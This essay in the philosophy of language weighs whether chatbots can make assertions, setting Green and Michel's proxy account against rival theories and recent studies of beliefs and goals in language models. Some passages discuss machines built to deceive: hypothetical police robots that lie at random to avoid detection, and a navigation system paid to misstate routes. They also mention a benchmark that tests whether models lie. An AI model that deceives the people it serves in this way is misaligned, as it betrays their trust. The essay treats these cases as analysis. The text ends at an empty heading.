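# Mitchell Green and Jan Michel on whether AI can assert, compared with rival views

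## What it takes to assert something

To assert something is to put it forward as true, as people do when they testify in court or tell a colleague that the meeting has moved. Chatbots now produce sentences that look exactly like assertions, and philosophers of language disagree about whether they are assertions and, if so, whose. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argue in *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022) that a machine could make assertions if it had aims of a certain kind and spoke for a person or institution that had authorised it.

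Suppose a passenger asks a railway company's chatbot about her journey, and it replies, "Your ticket is valid on the 18:10 train." She boards the 18:10, and the inspector says her ticket is not valid. She will want to protest that somebody told her otherwise, but it is unclear whether that was the chatbot, the company, the engineers, or nobody at all. The answer depends on what a string of words needs to count as an assertion, which philosophers were debating long before chatbots existed.

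### Three things to do with a sentence

Much of the vocabulary comes from J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher whose *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) founded the study of speech acts, or illocutionary acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry defines these as acts that you can perform by meaning that you are performing them. Asserting, promising and resigning are all speech acts. For example, saying "I resign" in earnest can be a resignation. Convincing is not a speech act, because saying "I hereby convince you" is not enough to convince someone.

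A speaker can utter a sentence without performing a speech act. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green illustrates what Austin called a phatic act with the Swahili sentence *Mbwa anabweka*. Someone who doesn't know what it means can still perform a phatic act by uttering it as a sentence of Swahili, aware that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. If dust settled on the floor in the shape of the same letters, there would be no phatic act, and in Green's view no words either, because grammar played no part in how the pattern arose.

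A locutionary act also requires the speaker to know what the sentence means. An actor playing Hamlet understands the line about having known poor Yorick, but he is not claiming to have known anyone of that name, so no one in the audience could accuse him of lying. Only an illocutionary act commits the speaker to what is said, as when a dog owner sincerely tells a worried neighbour that the dog barks.

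Green points out that the way we report speech reflects these differences. We can quote the puzzled speaker of Swahili word for word. We can say that someone who understood the sentence "said that the dog barks", and that someone who vouched for it "claimed" or "asserted" that the dog barks. The passenger can quote the chatbot without taking a position on whether it can assert anything, but if she complains that it *claimed* her ticket was valid, she is already assuming that it can.

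Her belief in the sentence doesn't help her case, because a misprinted timetable could also have led her to take the same train. Austin called effects such as persuading or alarming someone perlocutionary, and distinguished them from the speech act itself.

### What words mean and what speakers mean

The chatbot's sentence is ordinary English, and its words have what Green calls linguistic meaning, which is what they conventionally mean in a language, whoever produces them. This kind of meaning does not depend on what any one speaker knows. "Crepuscular" means active at dawn and dusk, even though most English speakers don't know this. Speaker meaning is what somebody aims to get across on a particular occasion, and it can differ from linguistic meaning. Green imagines a neighbour who says "That deerhound is beautiful" while admiring a wolfhound. The word "deerhound" refers to a different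 breed from the dog she means.

Some writers hold that chatbot text lacks even linguistic meaning. But even if the ticket sentence has linguistic meaning, that does not make it an assertion. A person who tests a microphone in a windowless room by saying "It's raining" may happen to say something true, but asserts nothing. Likewise, an engineer who types the ticket sentence to check that it fits on the screen asserts nothing. Both cases seem to lack speaker meaning.

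The standard account of speaker meaning goes back to H. P. Grice's 1957 paper *Meaning*. Grice wanted to explain the sense in which three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, where somebody uses a sign to communicate. He set aside the sense in which spots mean measles.

He built up his condition by way of cases in which something is still lacking. I put on my coat, and you conclude that I am going for a walk; I have influenced your beliefs without meaning anything. Nor is it enough to intend the influence. If I secretly leave Smith's handkerchief at the scene of a crime, I intend the police to suspect Smith, but I have not *told* them anything, since my plan works only if they fail to notice it. So the intention has to be open. Even openness falls short, Grice thought. Herod presents Salome with the head of St John on a charger, and makes no secret of wanting her to realise that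 John is dead. But she can see that for herself and need not take Herod's word for it. That leaves three requirements for a speaker to mean that something is so:

1. The speaker intends the hearer to believe it.
2. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise that intention.
3. The speaker intends the hearer to believe it at least partly because of that recognition.

Philosophers call this combination of intentions a reflexive-communicative intention. A clerk at a ticket window who says "Your ticket is valid on the 18:10" normally has it. He wants the passenger to believe him, wants her to see that he does, and expects her to take his word for it. If he had silently turned his screen to show her the fare rules, he would have been closer to Herod, because she could have relied on the rules instead of his word.

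The condition may be too strict, even for people. A mathematics teacher who proves a theorem wants her pupils to believe it because of the proof, whatever they make of her intentions, and yet she surely means what she says. People also talk in earnest to babies and to photographs of the dead. The three requirements may also be too weak, since a devious speaker can meet them all while hoping that the hearer won't notice that he does, which hardly looks like open communication. A fourth intention could be added to exclude him, but a more devious speaker could then meet all four in the same way. If people often mean things without Grice's full set of intentions, then a chatbot's lack of the full set doesn't by itself show that it can't mean things too.

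P. F. Strawson, in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (1964), used Grice's general account of meaning to explain speech acts. Austin had held that every speech act relies on "an accepted conventional procedure", over and above the conventions that give words their meaning. This is plausible for weddings and the naming of ships, but Strawson denied that it holds in general. He compared insisting on such a convention in every case to supposing that every love affair has to follow the *Roman de la Rose*. "The ice over there is very thin" can be a warning without any procedure for warning people. The remark is a warning because the speaker intends the hearer to take it as one, and the hearer can work that out. On this approach, to assert something is to utter a sentence with the intention of producing a belief in the way Grice described.

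If asserting were like marrying people, the railway company might be able to make a chatbot an asserter by setting up a procedure and getting the public to accept it. But if Strawson is right, we have to look for something in the chatbot, or behind it, that functions as an intention. Green and Michel keep Strawson's framework but replace intentions with "objectives", represented aims that need not involve consciousness.

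### An intention, a commitment or a rule

Not everyone thinks that intentions are central to assertion, and they are certainly not sufficient. Green gives an example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats in its entry on speech acts, of a nervous suitor fumbling in his pocket for a ring in front of Sidney. Sidney can see what he is trying to ask, and he knows that it shows, but he has not yet asked anything. He still has to say it and so publicly take on a commitment.

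A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment. She is right or wrong depending on whether the claim is true, and she can be challenged with the question "How do you know that?" Someone who conjectures has to give a reason but not a full justification, and someone who guesses doesn't have to give either.

Commitment accounts explain assertion entirely by the commitment a speaker takes on. In *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, Shapiro distinguishes two versions. The older one, from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, is modeled on the sworn affidavit. To assert something is to expose yourself to penalties if it turns out to be false, though usually the penalty is just some damage to your reputation for truthfulness. The newer version, from Robert Brandom, concerns what happens later in the conversation. An asserter has to justify the claim if someone properly challenges it, or else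 take it back. In the meantime, others may repeat the claim and refer doubters to her.

Shapiro prefers Brandom's version, because liability alone does not explain why asserters owe anyone reasons. A detective who declares, "I'll eat my hat if it turns out Smith isn't guilty," has staked something on Smith's guilt. But if asked for his evidence, he may be within his rights to reply that you should wait and see.

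A third family of accounts defines assertion by a rule. The best-known version is Timothy Williamson's, which holds that one must assert something only if one knows it. Liars and careless speakers who break this rule still make assertions, because they are subject to the rule even when they don't obey it. Williamson uses lotteries as part of his evidence. It seems wrong to tell someone flatly "Your ticket did not win" merely because it was very unlikely to win, and the rule explains why: you don't know that it lost. Rival theorists replace knowledge with truth, belief or good justification.

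Psychological experiments have not quite settled which rule people follow. In a study by John Turri, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry, people were asked about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex in her watch collection. Most said that she should not tell a guest she has one, which suggests that a proper assertion must at least be true. Later studies by Markus Kneer and others asked instead whether such an assertion was permissible or appropriate, and most people accepted false claims for which the speaker had good grounds. In the 18:10 case, if the fare table contained a misprint that nobody could have spotted, a human clerk who relied on it would have broken Williamson's rule but kept the rule about justification.

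Rules are easily confused with commitments, but a rule of Williamson's kind determines whether the act of speaking is correct, while a commitment, as Shapiro stresses, lasts until the speaker withdraws what she said. The accounts can also overlap, as in Peirce's view that an asserter both accepts liability and tries to convince the hearer.

On an intention account, the chatbot's sentence about the ticket is an assertion only if someone intended the passenger to believe it. The engineers had never heard of her, so they had no such intention. Perhaps the chatbot did, but people dispute whether software can have intentions. If it can't, there may have been no assertion.

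Peirce's version emphasizes who stands to lose if a claim is false. The company can lose money and customers, but the chatbot has no money, and it's hard to say what losing its reputation would mean for it. The chatbot seems to fit Brandom's version better, since it may cite the fare rules when asked how it knows and may retract the claim when corrected. But it's unclear whether it is *obliged* to do these things or is simply built so that it often does them.

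A rule account needs a further test for whether a thing is subject to a rule or has merely failed to work as its makers wished. The passenger will say that the answer was wrong and should never have appeared, but people also say that a stopped clock is wrong, and a stopped clock has not broken the rules of assertion. Two people could agree on every fact about the railway's software and still disagree about whether it had asserted anything, because they hold different accounts of assertion.

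### Speaking for someone else

So far, everything an assertion needs has had to be found either in the chatbot or in somebody else. In human speech, these requirements can be split between people. Green and Michel give the example of an official who announces that the city council approves spending on a new bus station. She isn't approving it herself, since she has no power to, and she may even have voted against it.

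Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, explains how this is possible. In his terms, the proxy is the person who speaks, and the principal is the person or body she speaks for. The same structure appears outside language. If I give a friend power of attorney and she signs the sale papers for my house, I have sold my house. For speech, Ludwig sets two main conditions. The principal must have authorised the proxy to speak on his behalf, and the audience must understand the general practice of speaking by proxy and know that this person has the authority. When both hold, the proxy's words commit the principal just as if he had said the same thing himself, even if he is asleep or dead when she speaks.

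Ludwig thinks that, strictly speaking, neither the principal nor the proxy makes an assertion in the ordinary sense. The principal asserts something through the proxy, who asserts it on the principal's behalf. A spokesman for President Nixon might therefore have believed that what he was saying was false, and the lie would still have been Nixon's. To be sincere, the spokesman need only believe that he is saying what his principal wants said.

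When the principal is a council or a company, belief matters even less. Ludwig describes a chess club that will meet in the library if the place is central, the time convenient and the facilities adequate. The members vote on each condition separately, and each passes by two thirds, yet every member thinks that one of the three fails. Ludwig holds that a group is sincere when its members are jointly committed to acting on what it says, so the club can still sincerely announce that the library meets all its requirements. He doubts that groups are agents in their own right, but Jennifer Lackey argues in *Group Assertion* that the group itself asserts, and can do so when no individual does. On either view, the railway company could have told the passenger that her ticket was valid even if no employee believed it.

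Ludwig (2020), in *What are Group Speech Acts?*, allows that groups also speak through press releases and website notices, which are not agents. But a notice repeats what someone wrote, whereas the chatbot composed a new answer for a passenger whom no one at the company had met. In that respect it resembles a press officer taking questions. Ludwig's spokesperson, however, is an agent who has to exercise her own agency in the role, and her intentions give her words their content. It is doubtful whether a chatbot has such agency or intentions.

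When a spokesperson chooses her own words, Ludwig holds that the principal may later disavow whatever goes beyond her authority or clearly contradicts her instructions, along with details too fine for him to have intended. If he knows what she said, has a chance to object and keeps quiet, in many contexts he will be taken to endorse it. A railway that deployed its chatbot to answer questions about tickets could hardly call a ticket's validity a fine detail. But it could say that the answer contradicted the fare rules it had supplied, and an employer would have good grounds to disavow a human press officer's statement if it contradicted her brief.

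## Green and Michel's argument that some machines could assert

Green and Michel start from something that machines can do without having minds, and then ask what would turn it into assertion.

### Signalling with sentences

In the biology of communication, a signal is a trait or behaviour that conveys information by design, and that design can come from natural selection. The bright skin of an Amazonian tree frog signals that the frog is toxic. A mutant with the same colours but no poison falsely signals that it is toxic. Odometers and doorbells also signal, because engineers made them to convey information.

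Green and Michel extend this idea to language. If designers build a system to convey the information its sentences encode, the system *verbally signals* the information in each indicative sentence it produces. The railway's chatbot probably meets this condition, since the company deployed it to answer questions about tickets. If so, it verbally signalled that the passenger's ticket was valid, just as the mutant frog signals poison.

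One objection is that a language model's makers built it only to continue text in likely ways. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, allow that this may be true of a model trained only to predict the next word. But they think further training can give a model the function of producing true or informative sentences, and they point out that people use chatbots largely because the sentences are informative often enough.

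Verbal signalling still falls well short of assertion, which on the usual view also takes an intention.

### Objectives instead of intentions

Green and Michel find a way around this in D. M. Armstrong's *Meaning and Communication* (1971). Armstrong thought that requiring intentions was needlessly demanding even for human speech. Intending to do something seems to require some confidence that you will succeed. A passenger who sprints after a departing train with almost no hope of catching it may not *intend* to catch it, but catching it is her objective. Armstrong argued that Grice's account of speaker meaning works just as well with objectives in place of intentions.

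Green and Michel have a further reason for the change. Someone who intends to do something but has not yet begun seems to have this intention partly through mental images and inner speech, which are normally conscious. An objective need not involve conscious experience. Neither need a belief, since there need not be anything it feels like to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. They see no reason why something that feels nothing couldn't have beliefs and objectives.

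But an objective is more than a goal. A robot vacuum cleaner has a goal, because it keeps adjusting its behaviour until it reaches a certain result, and even a plant has the goal of capturing more sunlight. We can explain what they do without supposing that either of them represents anything. Green and Michel therefore give four conditions, (a) to (d), under which we could reasonably describe a machine's internal representations as beliefs, with counterparts for objectives:

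| Condition | Belief | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Form | A proposition, such as "The marble is in the bowl" | A proposition or a command, such as "Put the marble in the bowl" |
| (b) Role | The system treats it as matching how the world is | The system treats it as matching how the world is to be changed |
| (c) Concepts | The system is complex and perceptive enough to tell marbles from dice and kumquats | A counterpart of the same condition |
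| (d) Inference | The system can get from "in the bowl" to "not in the cup" | A counterpart of the same condition |

To decide whether a machine meets these conditions, we look for the best explanation of its behaviour. If that explanation requires beliefs and objectives, we are justified in ascribing them to the machine. Simplicity makes an explanation better. A neuroscientist might in principle explain why a woman took her umbrella by describing her neurons, but it's much simpler to say that she believed it was raining and wanted to stay dry. By the same reasoning, a machine could have beliefs even if engineers could describe its circuits in full.

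### The letter from Missouri

Even if objectives replace intentions, Grice's account would still require the chatbot to have a layered objective, which is to get the passenger to believe its sentence partly because she recognises that objective. Green and Michel use the example of a tax letter to argue that a proxy does not need such an objective.

Green and Michel first point out that people can be committed to things they have never asserted. Suppose someone asserted in October 2020 that if Biden won the election, he would tackle the pandemic. She did not assert that he *would* tackle it, but once he had won, she was committed to that claim, and if he did nothing, she was mistaken. Similarly, a state that taxes all income at 6 percent is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, even if no official has heard of her.

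An official can then put such a commitment into words. In Green and Michel's example, a taxpayer receives a letter from Missouri's Department of Revenue stating that she has paid $1,234 of the $1,432 she owed, and that the department will add 10 percent if she misses the deadline for the remaining $198. The official who wrote it presumably had some objective, but he may not have cared whether recognising his intention was what led her to believe the figures. Green and Michel think he didn't need to care. He had the authority to speak for Missouri and kept to its existing commitments, so the letter records real assertions, along with a warning and a request. The department's name and powers provide the openness that was missing when someone planted Smith's handkerchief.

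As evidence, they say that the taxpayer will feel that somebody is telling her she underpaid. This is weak evidence, because she would feel the same if a fully automatic system had produced the letter. They also point out that the official could have rigged the figures, in which case he would have lied on the state's behalf. This is better evidence, but it shows that a proxy's remit is ambiguous. Missouri's tax law doesn't commit the state to demanding money that nobody owes. If a proxy's remit covers only what the principal's rules support, the rigged letter falls outside it. The letter counts as a lie told for Missouri only if the remit is broader and covers a subject such as tax bills.

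The passenger's complaint also depends on the broader reading. Her ticket was not valid on the 18:10, so the fare rules did not commit the company to saying it was. On the narrow reading, the argument would apply to the chatbot's correct answers but not to its mistake about her ticket.

### Traffic I and RobotCop

Green and Michel then imagine two machines that enforce speed limits in the Uckermark district of Germany. Traffic I is a set of roadside cameras connected to a system that writes letters. A driver who did 100 km/h in an 80 km/h zone gets a letter demanding €50, with a note that it is machine-generated and valid without a signature. Traffic I verbally signals that the driver owes €50, but Green and Michel doubt that it asserts this. They compare it to an automated supermarket till, which has the goal of collecting the right amount of money but lacks the mental representations that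 an objective requires.

RobotCops are mobile police robots that patrol the hard shoulder. They measure speeds, follow the weather forecast, and use ten years of traffic statistics to predict where accidents will happen. When one of them catches a speeding driver, it alerts another further along the road, which stops him and asks about the circumstances. Depending on his answers, the second robot may warn him or fine him up to €20. This discretion comes from a deep-learning system and need not involve conscious thought. Green and Michel suppose that RobotCops do their job about as well as human officers do. Since we explain what human officers do by their beliefs and desires, they conclude that we may explain what RobotCops do in the same way.

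Their argument then runs:

1. Some machines verbally signal as proxies for a principal, and what they signal falls within the principal's commitments.
2. When a machine does this, it performs a speech act, and it does so with communicative objectives but without reflexive-communicative ones.
3. Therefore, some machines perform speech acts in this way.

Green and Michel conclude only that machines capable of assertion are technologically possible, and they did not know of any that had been built. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a chatbot that fails them might still assert things on some other basis.

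### What the authority does and what the objectives do

Green and Michel support premise 1 with Traffic I and premise 2 with RobotCop, but Traffic I is a counterexample to premise 2. It verbally signals for the municipality, and its letters apply the municipality's traffic rules, so it fits the description in premise 2. The premise then implies that Traffic I performs speech acts and has communicative objectives, but Green and Michel have just said that it lacks objectives.

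The obvious repair is to add the missing requirement to premise 2: when a machine *that has communicative objectives* verbally signals as a proxy within its principal's commitments, it performs a speech act. Traffic I then cannot support premise 1, so RobotCop has to support both premises. The argument remains valid, but it now depends on whether a machine like RobotCop would really have objectives. Green and Michel's only evidence that it would is the sophisticated behaviour they imagined for it.

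Green and Michel could instead drop the objectives and treat authority as sufficient for assertion. Traffic I would then assert that the driver owes €50, and it would no longer matter whether RobotCop has beliefs or discretion. They can't accept this, as their answer to one objection shows, though some readers may not mind it, since the driver has to pay either way.

According to this objection, RobotCops perform speech acts only because the police have authorised them, and you can authorise almost anything. In the practice of triple talaq, as Green and Michel describe it, a husband who says "talaq" three times in front of his wife divorces her, whatever he intends. Perhaps a machine's words could have the same automatic force. Green and Michel agree that a proxy needs no particular mental abilities to be appointed, but they reply that warning and asserting, unlike this kind of divorce, don't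 depend on a special convention, so appointing something isn't enough to make it able to warn or assert. This reply is good only if the machine must also have objectives.

On the most charitable reading, authority and objectives serve different purposes. A human speaker usually wants to be believed and wants the hearer to see this. A proxy's authority makes up for the lack of the second aim, because everyone can see whom it speaks for, but it does not make up for having no aims at all. Putting the railway's logo above the chat window therefore could not by itself make the chatbot an asserter.

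### Lying and apologising

Another critic might argue that anything capable of asserting must be capable of lying, that lying is immoral, and that we can't morally assess a machine, except as a way of assessing its builders. It would follow that machines can't assert. Green and Michel answer that the moral rule against lying regulates assertion but isn't part of what assertion is, just as traffic laws regulate traffic, which could exist without them. Assertion may need some norm against saying what you don't believe, but this could be a norm of good conversation, like Grice's maxim "Do not say what you believe to be false."

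They add that the critic's premise is ambiguous. If it means that all *possible* lies are immoral, it is false. If it means that all *actual* lies are immoral, it doesn't apply to RobotCops, which don't exist. That second reply would fail once somebody built a RobotCop, so their response to the critic depends on the point about norms.

They also think that RobotCops could lie. Just as Volkswagen designed cars to hide their emissions during tests, a police force might design RobotCops to tell drivers who protest, "My radar registered that you were traveling 10 km/h over the speed limit," whether or not it's true. To avoid exposure, the force would have a random generator trigger the trick only a quarter of the time. Green and Michel offer this as further evidence that RobotCops can assert. But they define lying as asserting something you don't believe, so anyone who doubts that RobotCops can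 assert will also doubt that they can lie.

Ordinary people seem to have fewer doubts. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who knows that the manager doesn't want visitors. Ken thinks she is in her office, but he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. For some participants Ken was an experienced employee, and for others he was an advanced robot. In half of the stories the manager was in her office, and in the other half she had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so what he said was true.

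When the claim was false, 92 percent of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75 percent said that the human had lied and 64 percent said that the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also blamed the two about equally. They were less willing to say that the robot had *intended* to deceive, but only when the claim was true.

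The experiment suggests that the everyday concept of lying doesn't exclude machines. It doesn't show whether machines have the beliefs that lying requires, because Ken's thoughts are given in the story and participants could only answer yes or no when asked whether he lied. People also ascribe some mental states to machines but not others. Kneer cites another study in which participants accepted a machine's painting as art but denied that the machine had wanted to make a painting. He calls for replications with other scenarios and methods.

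Green and Michel are more doubtful about apologies. A sincere apology requires regret or remorse, which are feelings, whereas the belief required for a sincere assertion need not feel like anything. If the railway's chatbot wrote "I'm so sorry about your ticket," the apology would be insincere unless the chatbot could have experiences, even if it met the conditions for having beliefs and objectives.

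### Beliefs in current language models

Since 2022, researchers have tested language models for states that resemble beliefs and objectives. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, come closest to applying the best-explanation test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked sixteen questions, some about how likely something was and others about what to decide, sometimes in the form of a bet.

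If a model has a degree of belief about a case, a single number should connect all of its answers. Smolin and Wilder inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Using two numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve them.

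This fits Green and Michel's emphasis on simple explanations but is not quite what they ask for, because a belief can be useful for predicting behaviour without being *indispensable* to explaining it. As Smolin and Wilder say, a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

Their results also make it unclear what exactly has the belief. When they had two of the models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities the models gave depended on which line of reasoning had come first. So if anything believed that the ticket was valid on the 18:10, it may have been the chatbot in that one conversation, and the same software may have believed the opposite in another.

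Other evidence is less favourable. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal representations show little exact coherence under a formal theory of probability. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which models' reported confidence violated basic axioms of probability. But condition (d) requires only inferences like the one from the bowl to the cup, and people violate the axioms too. Consistency also seems to improve with model size. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, larger models gave consistent answers more often.

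Condition (c) is harder to judge. Williams and Bayne describe the worry that a system with access only to text could not grasp concepts such as *red* or *feathery*. This worry matters less for the railway's chatbot, because a ticket's validity depends on written rules and not on how the ticket looks. The most capable models plausibly meet the conditions for belief, at least on questions like those Smolin and Wilder asked.

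### Objectives in current language models

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a model that writes computer programs. They gave it tasks with several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting something. They found that 122 of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the current position, encoded the next step. Three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model began to write the code for a step, the researchers could turn this encoding into a matching English description more than 90 percent of the time.

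The encoding also affected what the model did. When researchers copied it into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model carried out the same step in up to 96 percent of cases, using the new language's syntax. So the encoding specified what to do but not how to do it, roughly as conditions (a) and (b) require of an objective.

The model repeatedly works out the next step from its instructions and what it has already written, rather than keeping the encoding in place while it works. Sen Sharma and colleagues say this rules out the encoding as a goal under theories that require a single lasting state, but not under theories that require only an explicit representation whenever the goal guides action. Green and Michel don't mention a lasting state in their conditions, so the conditions seem compatible with what the model does. A more serious shortcoming is that models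 of this size did not reliably stick to a goal when something unexpected got in the way.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a related weakness in a fairly small model that they had steer through a grid to a target square. They could recover a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long from the model's internal activity, and its moves broadly fitted both. When it needed a key to unlock a door on the way, it succeeded every time. But when they removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key.

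Neither experiment involves a *communicative* objective, which the repaired argument needs. Finding palindromes and reaching a square are not aims about an audience. To assert that the ticket was valid, the chatbot would have to represent the passenger's believing this as a goal. It could instead encode only "answer the question about the 18:10", without representing what she would believe afterwards. Researchers could look for this difference using Sen Sharma and colleagues' method. They could try to find an encoding of what the passenger is supposed to learn, copy it into a conversation with someone who has misunderstood the fare rules, and see whether the chatbot finds a different way to correct him.

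## Quasi-assertion, proxy speech and who answers for a chatbot's words

Green and Michel think that a machine could lie. Half a century earlier, the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that the machines he could imagine couldn't lie, and he concluded from this that they couldn't fully assert anything either.

In a 1973 essay on belief, Williams described a machine that prints out statements. It gathers information about its surroundings, draws inferences, and distinguishes what it states from what it merely supposes. But its inner state leads directly to the printout, so if the two don't match, something has broken. The machine wasn't trying to deceive you, because nobody gave it a way to do that. Williams thought that assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe", and that a machine which can't decide this asserts only in an impoverished sense.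 If the railway's chatbot is like his machine, its false answer about the 18:10 was a malfunction, like a ticket barrier jamming.

### Insincerity by design

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, replied that engineers can give a machine a way of being insincere. Suppose a coffee retailer pays the makers of a car navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The system's function is to state the fastest route, and people hold it to that standard. When it announces the wrong route, it hasn't malfunctioned, and we have to mention what the designers intended to explain the false statement.

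Williams could answer that the retailer is the insincere one. If a café owner turns a signpost round to bring walkers past his door, it is the owner who has acted in bad faith, not the signpost. The navigation system is a little closer to what Williams wanted, since it might calculate the fastest route and then announce another, but it still hasn't decided to deceive anyone.

Nickel can accept much of this, because he separates the source of the words from whoever answers for them. He points out that Google Maps can direct a driver from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, complete with a roundabout at step 110, though perhaps no human being had ever considered that set of directions. The engineers didn't compose them. Nickel calls an original source of messages a "speech actant", and he requires it to do five things:

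1. produce the content and force of its messages through its own inferences and use of language;
2. deliver them actively;
3. usually be sensitive to what makes an utterance appropriate, such as relevance;
4. usually respond to evidence and to the truth when it presents something as true;
5. be capable, at least in principle, of insincerity by design.

But he thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion or a promise. He compares the computer to Lisa, an eight-year-old whose father, Bart, sends her to buy whole wheat flour. She chooses the brand and talks to the shopkeeper, but anyone who wants to know why the family bought whole wheat flour should ask Bart.

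Nickel suggests that law or convention may assign responsibility to the person or company that deploys such a system, and he allows that otherwise nobody may be responsible. Green and Michel don't quite capture this view when they credit him with the idea that such systems speak for the engineers who designed them. The difference matters to the passenger, because the railway had authority over train tickets and a software firm that built the chatbot would not have.

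Green and Michel also complain that Nickel leaves the main question unsettled. He says in one place that existing systems are speech actants to a limited degree and in another that they are to a substantial degree, but promising and asserting don't seem to come in degrees. In Nickel's defence, the degrees mostly concern originality. Someone who retells a story with changes gradually becomes its co-author, and a machine could likewise be the partial author of a sentence that somebody wholly asserts. The complaint still has some merit, because Nickel's first condition requires both the force and the content of the message to come from the machine, yet he ends up tracing the force to someone else.

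### The airport loudspeaker

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, agree with Nickel that machines can be insincere. An engineer told them that when a call centre's recording says "your call is third in line", the designers may have chosen the number to keep callers patient. But they don't think a machine must be capable of insincerity to assert.

Freiman and Miller's main example is a gate announcement at an airport. An employee who reads it out over the loudspeaker makes an assertion. If a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker, the announcement has the same function and sounds the same to travellers, who learn the gate from it for the same reasons. Only the employee could be insincere, but Freiman and Miller see no good reason why that should matter here.

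They propose the term "quasi-testimony", which they use interchangeably with "quasi-assertion". A machine's linguistic output counts as quasi-testimony in a given context if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The makers designed the machine to produce this output in a way that, to the people who encounter it, sufficiently resembles human testimony.
2. The output conforms to an epistemic norm, a standard for what one may responsibly claim, that derives from or sufficiently resembles the norm for human testimony in that context.

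A date stamp on a photograph can qualify as a quasi-assertion, because we read it as we would a note from someone telling us when the picture was taken. Quasi-assertions must be linguistic, so a heart trace can't be one.

If "conforms" in the second condition meant that the output had to satisfy the norm, the chatbot's false answer might not count as a quasi-assertion. Freiman and Miller evidently mean something looser, since they accept that a date stamp may be false and speak of *holding* the output to the norm. On that reading, the chatbot quasi-asserted that the ticket was valid, and the passenger had what they call quasi-trust in it. She expected it to get her ticket right because that was its job, and not only because it had been right before.

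Green and Michel object that if the loudspeaker argument works, the computer's announcement is simply an assertion, and it is hard to see why we need the notion of a quasi-assertion. They also object that Freiman and Miller uncritically accept a functionalist view of speech acts, on which what matters is an utterance's function. This begs the question against anyone who doubts that machines have intentions, unless Freiman and Miller can explain how a machine could perform a speech act without intentions.

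The second objection is only partly fair. Freiman and Miller don't ascribe intentions to the loudspeaker. Their definition mentions design, resemblance and norms, and someone who is sure that machines have no intentions can accept all of it. But their loudspeaker argument suggests more than the definition, because there they treat the same function, experience and route to knowledge as enough for assertion. A follower of Grice will say that this leaves out the only thing that counts, whether somebody means what the announcement says. So Freiman and Miller beg the question if they conclude that the computer asserts, but not if they conclude only that it quasi-asserts. They waver between the two conclusions, which is why the first objection is stronger.

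The example is awkward for Green and Michel too. A simple announcement system has no objectives, so on their account it only verbally signals the gate. Yet a traveller sent to the wrong gate would be just as entitled to complain as if an employee had misread the screen. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they can allow that the airport told her the wrong gate in some other way, but they don't explain how.

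### What is left of the "quasi"

Freiman and Miller keep the prefix because they see four differences between human and machine assertion.

| Difference in 2020 | Their example | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are not playful | A flight attendant jokes that anyone smoking in the lavatory will have to leave the aircraft immediately | Largely gone |
| Machines follow scripts and can't leave their context | Google Duplex, an automated caller, could book a restaurant table but probably not field an unrelated question | Largely gone |
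| Machines make different kinds of error | A man's credit card was charged $81 billion for a tank of petrol | Disputed |
| Machines lack moral worth | We may owe a response to a victim who testifies | Disputed |

Today's chatbots joke, pretend and change the subject when asked, and Williams and Bayne treat this flexibility as one reason to take chatbot assertion seriously. Errors are harder to assess. A current language model would probably detect something odd about the petrol bill, but it might also make up a fare rule in flawless official prose, where a human clerk would be more likely to admit she wasn't sure.

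Freiman and Miller expected all four differences to last as long as the machines remained digital and ran code. That prediction has failed, because language models are digital and run code but do not show all four differences. Freiman and Miller had written that they would need to rethink the notion if machines came to make unscripted, playful assertions. Freiman later proposed the category "AI-testimony" for output that has propositional content, reaches the hearer with no other human directly involved, and seems to the hearer like a human's.

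Moral worth is a poor reason for keeping the "quasi", because a newborn baby has moral worth and asserts nothing. The baby and the machine both seem to lack responsibility for what they say, and Sparrow and Flenady (2025) build their case on that in *The Testimony Gap*. They follow Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking responsibility for justifying it. In one of his examples, a two-year-old walks confidently into a room and says that the house is on fire. The child doesn't understand the words and won't act on them by picking up a favourite toy and running.

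Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't be morally responsible, because we can't make sense of a machine feeling remorse or being punished. If Brandom is right, it follows that machines can't testify. They also conclude that a machine's "assertions" justify a belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them. That seems too strong, since tree rings justify beliefs about a tree's age even though nobody accepts responsibility for them. If the railway's chatbot were nearly always right about tickets, the passenger would have some reason to believe its next answer, whether or not anyone accepted responsibility for it. But if that answer was wrong, there might be nobody who owed her an explanation.

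### Having something to lose

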